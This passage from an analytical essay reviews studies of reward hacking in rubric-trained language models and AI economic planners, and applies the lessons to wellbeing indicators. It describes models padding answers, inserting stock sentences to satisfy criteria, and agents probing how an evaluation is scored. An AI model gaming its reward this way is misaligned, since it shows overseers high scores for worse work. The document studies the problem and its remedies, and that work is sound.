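About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only about 9% on verified correctness and things to avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can meet a safety criterion by adding a stock sentence telling the user to see a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues call their explanation of the decline correlational, but the pattern closely resembles what the theorems on omitted attributes predict. Long answers take up readers'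 time and attention, and the rubrics gave this very little weight.

### The same criteria, added up differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much of the damage comes from adding criteria together. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics and measured its *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage was the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

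| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum with a shorter limit on answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged together as a whole | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also name conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
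| Everything in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Appropriateness fell by more than half when the model was trained on the weighted sum. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference, but grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss.

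Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward is a sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the model must meet all three to get any reward, the same increase adds 0.018 for an easy criterion and 0.081 for the hard one. The model therefore gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often.

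The result supports the earlier case for floors and against plain averages, but the grouped versions still ended far below the untrained model. Scores add up across groups, so the model kept padding its answers to satisfy more groups. Putting everything in one group removed that incentive, but then about two-thirds of the batches of answers received identical rewards, which gave the model little to learn from. A strict veto on thirty indicators would give a planner much the same problem.

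Summing the criteria also lowered appropriateness in science, by 11 points, and in dialogue, by 7, but raised it by 16 in writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

Training the medical model to imitate a set of example answers, with no score to maximize, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as training with the best reward. This is the closest thing in these experiments to the flat salary in Holmström and Milgrom's model. However, the imitating model lost about five points on a separate test of difficult science questions. Imitation also requires good examples, which a ministry planning a river basin may not have.

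### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the system could never rely on any one of them. Without dropout, the better judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the better judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped.

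The method reduced the decline by only about a quarter. That fits the earlier argument that a planner that maximizes its expected score treats random weights like their averages. Yang and colleagues show that dropping criteria leaves the expected training update essentially unchanged. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, and they suspect that this noise explains the smaller decline.

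Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing near-duplicates as a group improved results further. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that remedies of this kind leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

### Proxies that correlate with the truth

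Most wellbeing indicators correlate with good lives, so it matters how far that correlation makes them safe to maximize. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, studies proxies that correlate with true utility across the situations a trusted policy leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, under which such a proxy is *hackable* if maximizing it yields lower true utility than the trusted policy does. Laidlaw and co-authors propose penalizing a system for leading to situations that the trusted policy rarely or never reaches.

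A simple bound shows why this can work. Let ρ be the correlation and D a statistical distance between the outcomes of the new policy and those of the trusted one. If gains are in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

(proxy gain − D√(1 − ρ²)) / ρ

If attributes in the 34-attribute world vary independently and equally across ordinary plans, a proxy built from 17 indicators has a correlation of 0.71 with true utility, and a proxy built from 33 has a correlation of 0.985. At a distance of 10, the proxy gain must exceed 7.1 to guarantee any gain in true utility with 17 indicators, but only 1.7 with 33.

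Using a broader set of reward signals greatly reduces the failure here. But if a new plan leads to outcomes that the trusted policy never produces, D is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

### AI planners in simulated economies

In the AI Economist (2022), an AI planner learns to set taxes for simulated people who gather wood and stone, build houses and trade. The planner maximizes either a welfare total that gives poorer people more weight or equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it matched the best known tax schedule in a simple economy and found new schedules in a more complex one. The survey cautions that the ranking of these schedules depends on the chosen welfare formula and on people responding only in ways the model includes.

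Multiplying equality by productivity still allows large trades between them, as the HDI's geometric mean does between its components. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) used the same product to compare planning methods. One method that tried to raise equality lowered productivity so much that its overall score suffered, so the composite worked as intended in that case.

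In *ADAGE* (2025), a planner raised households' welfare score by reducing how much people worked, which may be a real improvement if they prefer the free time. The result in *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) is more worrying because real wages fell below a living wage even though the composite welfare metric stayed above the researchers' minimum for the whole economy. People had more free time but too little money to enjoy it. Combining several components moved the failure from the total to one component, and a separate minimum for wages would have caught it.

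Timing also affected how well planners did. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the language model that set taxes reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare, as measured by a single formula, but less than 65% when it changed taxes before workers had time to adapt. These simulations are a weak test of broad targets because they mostly score the planner on one or two quantities and have no richer measure of welfare to show what it neglected.

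### What carries over to wellbeing indicators

Officials could copy one test from the medical experiments before giving any planner a score to maximize. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how the reward changed when the untrained model's answers were edited. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Officials could take an ordinary plan, add a change that helps nobody, such as keeping pupils on the school rolls for three extra years without teaching them, and see whether the score goes up. This would reveal easy ways to raise the score, and nobody would need to understand a complicated plan to run the test.

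Wellbeing dashboards have one advantage over the rubrics, which mostly reward adding content. About half of the UN group's 31 indicators record something bad, such as homicides, loneliness or dirty air, so a planner would find it harder to improve the dashboard just by adding things. It could still cause harms that the indicators don't cover.

Larger models didn't exploit their rewards more in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores in language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar growth in false credits in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but these models are all small by current standards and found their shortcuts by trial and error. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be mainly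 trying to learn how it was scored. This makes Wang and Huang's conjecture about a shift from neglect to tampering harder to dismiss.

Officials can't reproduce the better judge used in these experiments. A physician reading an answer about a feverish baby can notice that the advice to seek help is buried, but nobody can assess the basin plan that way. Even in the laboratory, better judges don't always agree. When two strong AI models compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time and the other about 90%.

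In the experiments, turning points and safe weights changed from one setting to another, which gives officials little reason to trust a limit carried over from small plans to large ones. If they found the turning point on plans small enough for experts to judge, such as where to put a single clinic, the same limit could already be too high for the whole river basin.
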